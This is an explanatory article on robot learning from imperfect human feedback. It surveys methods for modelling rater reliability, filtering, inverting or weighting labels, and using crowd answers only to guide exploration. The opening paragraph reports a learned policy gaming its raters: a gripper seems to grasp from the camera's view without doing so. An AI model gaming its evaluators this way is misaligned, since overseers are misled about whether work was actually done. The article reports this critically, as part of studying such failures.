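Christiano and colleagues' usual safeguard, collecting new comparisons during training, could not fix this. The flaw was in what the raters could see, so they would have made the same mistake with new clips from the same camera. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. The company reports that such behaviour appeared in some tasks but doesn't say how often.

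Button-pressing tasks can create the same difficulty because a gripper that stops a centimetre short of the button looks almost the same from directly above as one that has made contact.

### Is a label that contradicts the reward wrong?

The apparent grasp was clearly a failure, but when people's labels contradict a programmed reward, it is often harder to tell which is wrong.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's comparisons of a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The researchers call these contradictions noise. To test the effect of noise, they flipped a growing share of the labels for a simulated four-legged robot. Their method's performance declined only gradually as the share rose to 20%, where it still beat the alternatives. As the share approached 50%, the performance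 of every method they tested dropped. They conclude that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their results with the pen.

The paper's own results make that conclusion doubtful. If 60% of the labels were effectively flipped, most labels would favor the wrong behavior, and a program that treated them as correct should learn to handle the pen badly. Yet the paper's method scored 70.2 on the dataset with 60% contradictions and 89.0 on the other. A rival method scored 76.3 and 75.1. A third scored only 4.5 and 14.4, so high scores weren't guaranteed.

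One explanation, raised earlier, is that people applied a different standard. Another is that the labels contributed little. These programs also learned from recordings of the hand at work, and a program that stays close to recorded behaviour can perform well even when its reward is wrong. The researchers knew of this problem and ran most of their tests on other tasks to avoid it. Training on the same comparisons with the answers shuffled would show how much the labels mattered.

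Labels can also contradict each other because people weigh time differently. Suppose clip 1 earns a reward of 2 on its first move and nothing after that, while clip 2 earns 2.2 on its third move. Clip 2 has the higher total, but a rater who discounts each later move by a factor of 0.9 would value it at about 1.78 and choose clip 1 without making a mistake. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that when people demonstrate a task with this kind of short-sightedness, the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the bias. A slight bias should therefore cause only a small error on average.

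Correcting for a rater's discounting is difficult because nobody can observe their discount factor directly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that research in psychology and economics has also shown that people don't usually discount by a constant factor.

OpenAI reports that some of its programs learned more from people's comparisons than from the task's programmed reward, because the people had shaped the reward better than its programmer had. Counting every label that disagrees with the programmed reward as an error would therefore include some labels that help the robot learn.

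A program can also learn the wrong thing from labels that are all correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studied robots that use comparisons to learn how dangerous their behaviour is. Accidents tend to lead to further accidents, so a few attempts can be far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose nine attempts each have a danger score of 1 and a tenth, with a collision, has a score of 50. The average is 5.9, above a safety limit of 3.

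The Bradley–Terry model only has to rank the collision as worse. Once the collision's learned cost is 5 points above the others, the model predicts the raters' choice with 99.3% confidence, and further training changes little. With learned costs of 1 and 6, the average would be 1.5, and the robot would treat the policy as safe. Li and colleagues found that the standard model underestimates such costs and that the resulting policies take more risks.

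### What happens when a program trusts its raters too much?

Programs that infer a reward from comparisons often include a number β for how reliably people choose the better option:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

At β = 0, people choose at random. The higher β is, the more likely they are to pick the clip with the higher reward. Leaving β out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1.

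Suppose a program compares two candidate rewards, the correct one and its exact opposite. The rater answers five close comparisons correctly, each with a gap of 1 between the clips, and then hits the wrong key on an obvious pair with a gap of 10. The evidence for the correct reward adds up to 5β and the evidence against it to 10β. The program then assigns the wrong reward a probability of 99% if β = 1, but only 62% if β = 0.1, which further answers can more easily change.

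In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much the choice of β matters. Simulated people gave feedback in small grid worlds, and a program had to infer which colours of square they liked. One version always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the version that estimated β did much better. Overestimating reliability was harmful, while underestimating it made less difference.

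The researchers also proved why one mistake is worse than the other. If a person always chooses the best option, the correct reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever value of β the program uses. If the person makes a bad choice, the probability of that choice under the correct reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. A program that uses a high β, which assumes near-perfect raters, therefore has to explain each bad choice with some other reward.

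A single number like β can't describe every kind of mistake, however. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people and people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Estimating β helped with the short-sighted people but not with the optimists, and in many cases the program still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. In a test with seven real people, estimating β helped when they demonstrated the task with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference to comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

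Griffith and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion ten years earlier. In their games, when labels were right 80% of the time, assuming they were always right sped up learning, while assuming they were right only 55% of the time removed almost all the benefit. They recommended slightly overestimating the labels' accuracy.

The results probably differ because their program also received the game's points, which could correct it when it trusted a wrong label. Ghosal and colleagues' program had only a handful of human choices to learn from. A robot that learns only from crowdworkers' ratings also lacks a second signal to correct it, so overestimating the ratings' reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it, even though underestimating it means paying for more labels.

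## How can a robot correct and combine unreliable labels?

Suppose a rater clicks "good" on 86% of the steps a gripper takes towards a button and 14% of the steps it takes away from it. She may want the robot to press the button and mislabel 14% of the steps, or she may want it to stay away from the button and mislabel 86% of them. Both explanations predict the same labels, so more labels from her won't help a program choose between them.

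The second explanation sounds absurd only because we assume that people usually click what they mean. That assumption comes from outside the labels, and every method of correcting labels needs a similar one. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that a learner can't recover from a bad reward signal without additional information. Assuming that people are usually right still doesn't settle milder cases. A rater who rejects early forward moves may misunderstand how the arm works, or she may want it to line up sideways first for a reason the designer hasn't thought of.

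STEADY, the filter from Tufts, relies on how a person's scores fall into two groups. Other methods use a reward from the task itself, agreement among raters, or the learner's own predictions. Some of the newest methods treat many disagreements as real and learn more than one reward.

### Checking labels against the task's own reward

A robot can sometimes detect whether it has succeeded. For example, if its gripper closes completely when it tries to grasp a cup, it has missed, and if something stops the gripper partway, it is probably holding the cup. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use this kind of signal in a filter called REPaIR ("Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources"), which keeps, inverts or discards each label before passing it to a learning algorithm such as policy shaping.

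For every combination of state, action and label, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any attempt that included it. Call this number B. REPaIR compares B with the lowest and highest such numbers on record:

trust in "good" = (B − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

trust in "bad" = 1 − (B − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

REPaIR keeps the label if the trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it if the trust is in between. The idea is that a move can't have been disastrous if it was part of a successful attempt.

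In the team's cup-grasping task, a gripper moved over a four-by-four grid. The robot lost 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed grasp, and gained 100 for a successful grasp. The thresholds were 0 and 0.95. Suppose the robot has never grasped the cup, and its lowest score on record is −12, from an attempt with two moves and a failed grasp. The cup is two squares to the right. The gripper steps left, then right three times, and grasps it. The labels for the four steps are "bad", "good", "bad" and "good", and only the second "bad" is a mistake.

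The attempt earns −4 + 100 = 96, a new record, so B is 96 for all four labels. Trust is 1 for each "good" label and 0 for each "bad" one. REPaIR keeps both "good" labels and inverts both "bad" ones, including the "bad" label that was correct.

In the next attempt, the gripper goes straight to the cup and earns 98. This attempt also includes the useful step that was mistakenly labeled "bad", so REPaIR continues to invert that label. The step to the left still has a B of 96. If the gripper takes that step again and gets another "bad", trust in the label will be 1 − 108/110, or about 0.02, and REPaIR will discard it. A mistaken "good" for the same step would have a trust of 0.98, and REPaIR would keep it. The filter is therefore good at correcting mistaken criticism of useful moves, but it barely lowers its trust in praise for a detour, because a detour reduces the score by only two points out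 of 110.

In simulation, a program had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A simulated rater labelled every move correctly in some states and incorrectly in the rest, so the mistakes were systematic. The team added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two combinations of TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared each version with the same algorithm run at ten fixed levels of trust in the labels. The table shows how many of the ten levels did significantly worse than REPaIR and how many did significantly better.

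| States labelled correctly | Policy shaping: worse / better than REPaIR | TAMER-P: worse / better | TAMER-W: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 |

REPaIR helped most when 40% of the states had correct labels. When the labels were mostly right, a designer who knew this could often do better by choosing a fixed level of trust in them. REPaIR is more useful when nobody knows how good the labels are. Even with the filter, policy shaping beat learning from the task reward alone only when at least 60% of the states had correct labels.

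The team also tried REPaIR on a real Kinova Jaco arm, the model used at Tufts, but with labels from an object detector instead of people. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can run on a robot but provides no evidence about crowdworkers. The detector labeled a move "good" when the gripper got closer to the cup and "bad" otherwise, but it often made mistakes because the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of the states and partly in another 12.5%. Over five runs of 40 attempts each, policy shaping averaged a reward of 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with high trust in the labels and 1,027 with low trust, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

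REPaIR also assumes that the task's reward includes everything people care about. If raters click "bad" because the arm swings the cup and spills the coffee, but the robot still ends up holding the cup, REPaIR may change their ratings to "good".

### When does a majority vote fail?

If the robot has no reward to check labels against, it can compare raters with one another. The simplest method is to show several people the same clip and use the majority's label. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when three raters make mistakes independently.

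| Three raters | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each is wrong 14% of the time | 5% |
| One is wrong 5% of the time, the other two 40% | 18% |
| Two share a mistaken belief, and all three slip 14% of the time | 77% of the moves the belief affects |

Voting works well when the raters are similar. In the second row, it does worse than using only the careful rater's labels, because the other two raters can outvote her. In the third row, one person's correct labels are in the minority, so they lose the vote.

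The program can solve the second problem if it can tell who is careful. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the right labels and each person's error rate together. Roughly, the program guesses the right labels, checks how often each person matches them, gives the more accurate people more weight, and repeats.

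*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates the weights in one step from how often raters agree. The two possible answers to a comparison can be written as +1 and −1, with each assumed to be right half the time. Reliability here means 1 minus twice a person's error rate, so it is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. If people make mistakes independently, the average product of two people's answers equals the product of their reliabilities.

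In the second row of the table, the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The careful rater's answers, multiplied by either of the others' answers, average 0.18. The two careless raters' answers average 0.04. A program that sees only these averages can calculate the careful rater's reliability:

0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, and √0.81 = 0.9

Nobody had to supply the right answers. But −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81, and it would mean all three raters are wrong more often than right. Ruling this out requires assuming that most of the crowd is better than chance.

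With a larger crowd, Crowd-PrefRL puts all the pairwise covariances in a matrix and takes its leading eigenvector, which is roughly the set of weights that best accounts for the pattern of agreement. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the raters' answers and v₁, v₂ and so on are their weights, the combined label is

label = sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …)

With weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the careful rater would outvote the other two. But the matrix includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which distorts the weights in a small crowd. With these three raters, the formula would give the careful rater only about 1.3 times the weight of each other rater, so the other two would still outvote her together. The distortion shrinks as the crowd grows.

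Chhan and colleagues tested crowds of 7, 11 and 15 simulated raters, most of whom were wrong on 15% to 40% of comparisons. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The gap was larger when raters differed more in accuracy. In one crowd of 15, the weighted labels were about four points more accurate and also led to better policies for three simulated walking and running robots. In a crowd where the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the policies differed less.

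A program can also use the weights to find a minority of raters with a different goal. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a one-legged robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the two groups had clearly different weights. After 100,000 steps, the robot could do both, so the raters no longer disagreed about its behaviour and their weights no longer distinguished the groups. Finding a minority therefore depends on which clips the program shows the raters.

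These results come entirely from simulated crowds, whose mistakes really were independent. The method also requires everyone to label every comparison, so a crowd of 15 has to give 15 times as many answers as a single rater.

### Learning whom to trust, ignore or invert

A crowdworker who misreads the instructions and clicks the worse clip every time is a nuisance in a majority vote, but a program that detects the pattern can reverse the labels and use them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to do this. They give each rater k a number αₖ, which the program learns along with the reward:

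P(rater k prefers clip 1) = exp(αₖR₁) / (exp(αₖR₁) + exp(αₖR₂))

This is the same formula as the one with β, the number for how reliably people choose, except that each rater has their own value, α, which can be negative. If clip 1's total reward is 2 points higher than clip 2's, a rater with α = 1 picks clip 1 88% of the time, one with α = 0 picks it half the time, and one with α = −1 picks it 12% of the time. In effect, the program uses the first rater's labels, ignores the second's and reverses the third's.

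All the raters' answers train the same reward model, so raters don't have to label the same clips and the method needs far fewer labels than Crowd-PrefRL. An earlier method, from *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023), learns from recorded behaviour and estimates the reliability of each comparison separately. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it bases each estimate on the rater's identity, other people's labels for the same pair and the reward model's current prediction.

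If the program reverses the sign of every reward and every α, its predictions stay the same, but the robot learns to do the opposite of what people want. To deal with this, Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model at zero and initially trust all raters equally, so the first training steps follow the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who always leaned the wrong way, the program found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who always leaned the wrong way, it learned the opposite goal in all 200. When it started from large random rewards, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority.

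The team also simulated four raters for an arm that had to sweep an object into a hole. When one rater gave reversed labels, the arm succeeded about 85% of the time with learned trust. It succeeded about half as often with RIME, which judges each label separately without tracking who gave it, and hardly ever with no correction. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, all the methods learned something and the gaps between them were smaller.

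A single number per person can't show which kinds of moves that person tends to mislabel. A rater who mistakenly rejects early forward moves would still get a positive α if most of her labels were correct, so the program would still count those rejections as evidence that the moves were bad.

Inverting labels can also misrepresent people. Suppose three raters prefer the short route around the mug, and Ben prefers the long one because it keeps the arm away from the mug. If all of Ben's comparisons are between such routes, the program may give him a negative α and count his answers as support for the short route. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method could override valid minority preferences, and they consider inversion appropriate only when everyone shares the same goal.

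### Trusting what the learner already predicts

A program can also look for labels that don't fit the pattern it has learned so far. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training their predictions usually match correct labels better than they match random mistakes.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to comparisons. The program calculates the usual training penalty for each answer, trains on answers with a low penalty, and sets aside those with a higher one. If the penalty exceeds 6.9, meaning that the model's predicted probability for the rater's choice was below one in a thousand, the program reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version. The threshold for setting answers aside starts lenient and tightens during training because the program's early predictions are poor.

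Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on a simulated arm that pressed a button. Simulated raters compared pairs of clips, and the team reversed some of the answers at random. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

| Wrong answers | 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | – |
| 20% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| 30% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

With 30% wrong answers and 20,000 comparisons, the same learning method without the filter succeeded 22% of the time. With a simpler filter that just drops the worst-fitting answers, it succeeded 74% of the time, so most of the gain may come from ignoring suspicious answers rather than reversing them.

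RIME can make bad labels usable, but it still needs many more of them when the error rate is high. At the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured, one person would need about 19 hours to make 10,000.

The team also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Their choices contradicted a reward written by experts almost 40% of the time. Even so, the robot trained with RIME on 100 comparisons learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than with the unfiltered method. This is encouraging, but some of the contradictions may not have been mistakes. The arm struggled when 30% of the answers were wrong at random, so it would be surprising if a robot could learn a backflip from 100 answers with 40% random mistakes, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

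*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) applies a similar filter to good-or-bad labels. It first trains a classifier on a few dozen labels known to be correct. As new labels arrive, it keeps those that best fit the classifier's predictions and reverses those that fit worst, then trains both the policy and the classifier on these labels. In a pole-balancing task, it learned even when 40% of the labels were wrong, whereas ordinary COACH failed with the same limited number of labels. Given unlimited labels, ordinary COACH eventually learned too, as one would expect when mistakes are random.

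The filter requires an error rate for the labels, which a designer would have to estimate for real people. The method still worked when the team trained the classifier on labels with 10% or 20% errors instead of correct ones, but it got worse at 30%. A program supplied all the labels, and none of the tasks involved a robot arm.

In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) used people's brain signals to teach a simulated arm to reach a target around an obstacle. A classifier predicted from each signal whether the person had just seen the arm make a mistake, but for most people it was right only 55% to 73% of the time. The program stored the labels that matched its own confident predictions separately and trained on them more often. In a test with simulated labels, 60% of all the labels were correct, compared with 80% of those in the store.

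The resulting policy was still poor, but good enough to guide the arm towards the target while the arm learned from a simple task reward: a bonus for arriving, a penalty for hitting something and a small penalty for each step. The arm learned the task with four of the six people. For the other two, the classifier was right only about 51% of the time, so their labels contained almost no information for a filter to recover.

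Filters like these can make a shared or consistent mistake worse. An example is the rater who wrongly believes that early forward moves are bad and marks them "bad" 86% of the time. The learner soon predicts "bad" for those moves, so the labels that disagree with its predictions are the 14% she marked "good" by accident, which are the only correct ones. A filter that reversed them would raise the share of wrong labels on these moves from 86% to 100%.

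### Why a filter can delete useful disagreement

Disagreement can contain information even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short route around the mug and 30% prefer the long one. The Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the short route. If a filter removed the minority's answers as errors, all the remaining answers would favour the short route, and training would keep widening the gap. The robot would then overestimate how strongly people prefer the short route, and might take it even when the mug was full and the detour added only one move.

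In *PrefMoE* (May 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They adapted RIME to learn from a fixed set of comparisons labeled by ten people and tested it on five tasks with a simulated arm. On average, the arm succeeded 62.5% of the time with RIME's filter and 62.7% with a similar, simple reward model that had no filter. For pressing a button, the filter lowered success from 66.4% to 63.8%. Yuan and colleagues think the filter mostly removed close calls, such as clips near the moment of contact, and few real errors. They did not check the removed labels individually, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

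PrefMoE keeps all the labels and learns four reward models at once. A shared network processes the robot's movements, and another part of the program sets each model's weight for a particular clip. If one model gives a clip 1 point, another gives it 4, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the clip's reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. One model might learn to reward stability and another speed, and the program can give more weight to whichever better explains people's choices in a given situation.

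The fairest comparison is with PrefMMT, which has the same design but only one reward model. The table shows the arm's average success rate over five training runs.

| Task | PrefMoE | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 81.4% | 78.6% |
| Closing a drawer | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| Closing a window | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Opening a door | 74.7% | 80.8% |

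The gain of 2.8 points for pressing a button is small, and with only five runs per method, chance could explain it. PrefMoE also did six points worse at opening a door. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judged that task mainly by whether the arm made contact, so there was little variety for several models to capture. Averaged over all five tasks, PrefMoE's advantage was 1.2 points.

PrefMoE's advantage over the single model was clearer with more raters, although the team tested this only on simulated walking and running robots. They kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how many people made them. With 10 people, the two models did about equally well. With 100, the single model did noticeably worse, while PrefMoE hardly changed and was about seven points ahead.

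The team also reversed random labels from the 100 people, again with the walking and running robots. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert policy.

| Method | No labels reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 |
| Single reward model | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| Adapted RIME | 67.3 | 59.8 |

RIME lost the fewest points, as expected of a method designed to remove random mistakes. It started lower partly because its reward model scores each step separately, while the other two take the whole movement into account. A filter might therefore do better with a stronger reward model, and Yuan and colleagues suggest combining their method with one.

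PrefMoE chooses its weights based on the clip, without information about who is rating it. If half the raters prefer the long route and half prefer the short one for the same pair of clips, the best it can do is predict an even split. It can learn that people care about different things in different situations, but it still produces one reward and one robot policy for everyone.

### Giving each group of raters its own reward

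If people want different behaviour in the same situation, a program can learn a separate reward for each person, but a single person rarely provides enough labels. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore sort people into a few groups with similar preferences. Grouping also leaves fewer policies to test before release, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons because US rules require software validation and clinical evaluation for them.

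PREC first learns to represent the robot's movements without using any labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect this step. It then assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels, retrains each model on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Labels from people outside the group also count a little, which keeps the model for a very small group from fitting that group's mistakes too closely. The designer chooses the number of groups in advance, and PREC trains one policy for each.

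Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated people and four simulated walking or running robots. The people placed different weights on qualities such as stability, energy use and a regular gait, and each labelled only 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied them better than either a single shared policy or a separate reward model for each person, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. These results mostly held when the team altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

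However, the simulated people all used the same cutoff for "good". Real raters differ in strictness, so the program might group lenient and strict people separately even if they want the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people or physical robots.

Grouping also can't distinguish a shared preference from a shared misunderstanding. If ten crowdworkers reject forward moves until the gripper has lined up with the button, PREC could give them their own reward model, which would train the robot to always line up first. Someone has to ask those ten people why they object, unless the designer keeps labels out of the reward.

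## Can crowdworkers help without their labels becoming the reward?

One way to keep labels out of the reward is to use them only to decide where the robot should practise. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward normally both defines success and guides the robot's exploration. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people guide only the exploration, by choosing which of two states the robot has reached is closer to the goal. The robot then practises around the states that seem close, but it learns how to move from its own recordings, without using the labels.

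If crowdworkers' labels can help the robot without becoming its reward, a worker who picks the wrong picture wastes some of the robot's time but doesn't teach it the wrong behavior. In MIT EECS's announcement of the work, *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Marcel Torne says that if the labels did become the reward, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously."

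### How the robot explores

Suppose a gripper starts ten squares to the left of a button and picks among its five moves at random. The chance that its first ten moves all take it to the right is about 1 in 10 million. HuGE splits the search into shorter stretches by repeating five steps:

1. The program picks a *breadcrumb*, a state the robot has already visited, favouring states that people's answers place near the goal.
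2. The robot uses its current policy to head for the breadcrumb, and stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. From there, it makes a fixed number of random moves.
4. The program retrains the policy on the recorded movements.
5. People compare pairs of visited states, and the program updates its estimates of how far each state is from the goal.

If each breadcrumb is two squares closer than the last, the gripper needs only two lucky moves in a row at each stage, which happens one time in 25. Five stages would take about 125 attempts on average, provided the gripper can return to each breadcrumb.

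The program estimates the distances from people's answers with the Bradley–Terry model. It then picks state i as the breadcrumb with a probability proportional to

exp(−α × dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the estimated distance to the goal, and α sets how strongly the estimates affect the program's choice of state. Suppose the robot has visited three states at distances 1, 2 and 3. The table shows how often the program picks the closest one, first with correct estimates and then when mistaken raters have reversed the order.

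| α | Correct estimates | Reversed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% |

With reversed estimates, the robot still practises from the best state about once in 11 attempts when α = 1, but only about once in 420 when α = 3. Wrong labels therefore slow the search, and much more so when the program gives them more weight.

### Learning from attempts that miss

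A robot that has never reached the button has no successful attempts to copy. *Hindsight relabelling* gets around this by treating every attempt as a successful way to reach wherever the robot ended up. It requires a policy that takes a goal as well as a state, written π(a | s, g), so that the robot can use one policy to practise reaching many places.

Suppose the gripper starts at square (0, 0), where the first number counts squares to the right and the second counts squares forward. The button is at (3, 0). The gripper moves right, forward and right, and stops at (2, 1), so it has missed. The program relabels the attempt as follows:

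| Gripper's square | Goal, chosen afterwards | Move to copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 1) | Right |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) or (2, 1) | Forward |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | Right |

Three moves give six training examples, and the program adjusts the policy to make the recorded moves more likely in each case. When a later attempt happens to reach the button at (3, 0), the same procedure turns that attempt into examples of how to get there.

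The relabelled examples are not always optimal, although Torne and colleagues call them that. If the gripper moves right, left, right and right again, ending on a square to the right, the recording includes the step to the left, and the policy copies that too. Direct moves should outnumber such detours over many attempts, because they reach the goal more often. Still, the policy depends on what the robot happened to record, and the labels influence that because they affect where the robot practises.

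### What a wrong label can still affect

In TAMER, the rater who thinks a gripper should line up sideways before moving forward would mislead the robot, because it would learn to do what she approves of. In HuGE, she would judge lined-up squares to be closer to the goal than they are, and the gripper would practise there more often. Once it had pressed the button by any route, it could learn that route from the recording. Her belief could make one route more common in the recordings, but it would not change the goal.

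That protection exists because the designer has already specified the goal. HuGE assumes that the designer can give the robot a goal state, such as the final positions of some blocks or a picture of a finished drawing. People's answers help the robot reach that state but can't correct a badly chosen goal. A goal state also describes only how things should end, so people can't use HuGE to tell the arm to keep away from the mug on its way to the button.

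Whether the simulated hand would still learn to hover in front of an object instead of grasping it depends on how the designer describes the goal. If the goal includes the object's position in the hand, people might mistake hovering for grasping, but the robot would only practise more in front of the object, which might even help. If the goal is a camera picture, the robot might not be able to tell hovering from success either, and the original problem could return.

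The robot must also reach the goal at some point. Torne and colleagues argue that the policy still converges to the best solution when labels are wrong or missing, because the robot keeps exploring. But convergence can take a very long time on a physical arm, as the 1-in-10-million example suggests.

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in a simulated four-room maze, where the robot started about 1.6 units from the goal. A program compared states by their distance to the goal, and the team added random noise to those distances at levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The robot took longer to succeed as the noise increased, but it succeeded at every level. If the noise level is a standard deviation and each distance gets its own error, a comparison between states one room apart (0.5 units) would be wrong about 12% of the time at a level of 0.3 and 36% at a level of 1. The test would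 then cover random error rates well above the 14% estimated for the Tufts workers.

The team did not test what happens when raters share a mistaken belief. At the highest noise level, the estimates favoured three separate areas, only one of which contained the goal, and the robot learned to reach all three. This is encouraging, but the estimates still included the right area. Raters who judged by straight-line distance might consistently send the robot to the wrong side of a wall.

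### Is it better than learning a reward?

Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with the standard approach of training a reward model on comparisons. Simulated raters gave the labels for both. A third program used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward-model version but learned directly from the reward that the simulated raters used. The table shows how far each was from the goal after training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own scale.

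| Task | HuGE | Reward model from labels | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing an object around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

In the maze, the original reward worked but the reward model did not, so turning the labels into a reward did harm. In the three robot arm tasks, the original reward worked about as badly as the reward model. Much of HuGE's advantage in those tasks must come from how it explores and learns, or from the original reward being a poor guide. These results are good evidence for HuGE as a learning method, but weaker evidence that labels make bad rewards.

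### The crowd and the kitchen

For a test with real people, the team recruited 109 non-experts in 13 countries. They were unpaid acquaintances of the collaborators, not crowdworkers from a platform, and about 39% had a graduate or professional degree. The robot was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. Participants watched a video of a successful attempt, then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one closer to completing the task or clicked "I don't know". The team suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes, and collected 2,678 answers in total.

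Torne and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,670 labels from four annotators, and again with labels from a program. All three versions started with five demonstrations. The arm learned best with the crowd's labels, and the team concludes that a wider variety of raters does no harm.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the crowd gave 60% more labels than the four annotators, which may account for its lead over them. The program's labels came from a simple formula that the team had not tuned, so the crowd's lead over the program may be due more to a weak formula than to the quality of the crowd's labels. Nobody measured how often the 109 people were wrong.

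When the robot asked for labels more often in the four-room maze, it succeeded after fewer movements but used more labels in total. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 20 or 100, while asking for one at a time was clearly worse. Asking often makes sense on a physical robot, where movements take longer than a labeler's clicks.

### Labels on a real robot

Torne and colleagues then trained a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, on two tasks, starting each with five imperfect demonstrations. It learned to pick up socks and put them in place with about 130 labels over 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), and to draw the letter U with 150 labels over six hours. MIT EECS says the labels for these tests came from the 109 volunteers, but according to the paper, a single annotator labelled each task. The real-robot results therefore show that HuGE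 can work with very few labels, but they provide no evidence about crowds.

The robot also needed its surroundings reset after every attempt. A mechanism pulled the socks back to the corners, and a script made the arm wipe the drawing board. Without a reset, HuGE can get stuck. For example, if the arm has pushed a bowl into a corner, HuGE might pick a breadcrumb where the bowl is in the middle of the table, which the arm hasn't yet learned to achieve.

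*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this in a follow-up called GEAR ("Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning"). The robot alternates between practising the way to the goal and the way back to the start. Before picking a breadcrumb, GEAR checks how often its recordings contain a path from the robot's current state to each candidate, and drops candidates with too few such paths. It then chooses among the rest by their estimated distance, as HuGE does. If no candidate is left, the robot moves at random. In a simulated pushing task without resets, GEAR reached a much larger share of its breadcrumbs than HuGE, even though HuGE had more time to reach each one.

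The team then trained GEAR in the simulated four-room maze with labels from four sources:

| Source of labels | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Experts, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One non-expert | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

The robot learned the task with all four, and Balsells and colleagues found that non-expert labels did not make it perform worse. The non-experts' labels may still have been less accurate, since a method that tolerates wrong labels should succeed even with careless raters, and the maze was simple.

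The Mechanical Turk workers had also passed more checks than those at Tufts. They needed the site's "Masters" qualification, and four of their twelve questions had known answers. Workers failed if they did worse than one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on those four. The team excluded 12 of the 78 participants. It paid 50 cents for about two minutes' work, or $15 an hour.

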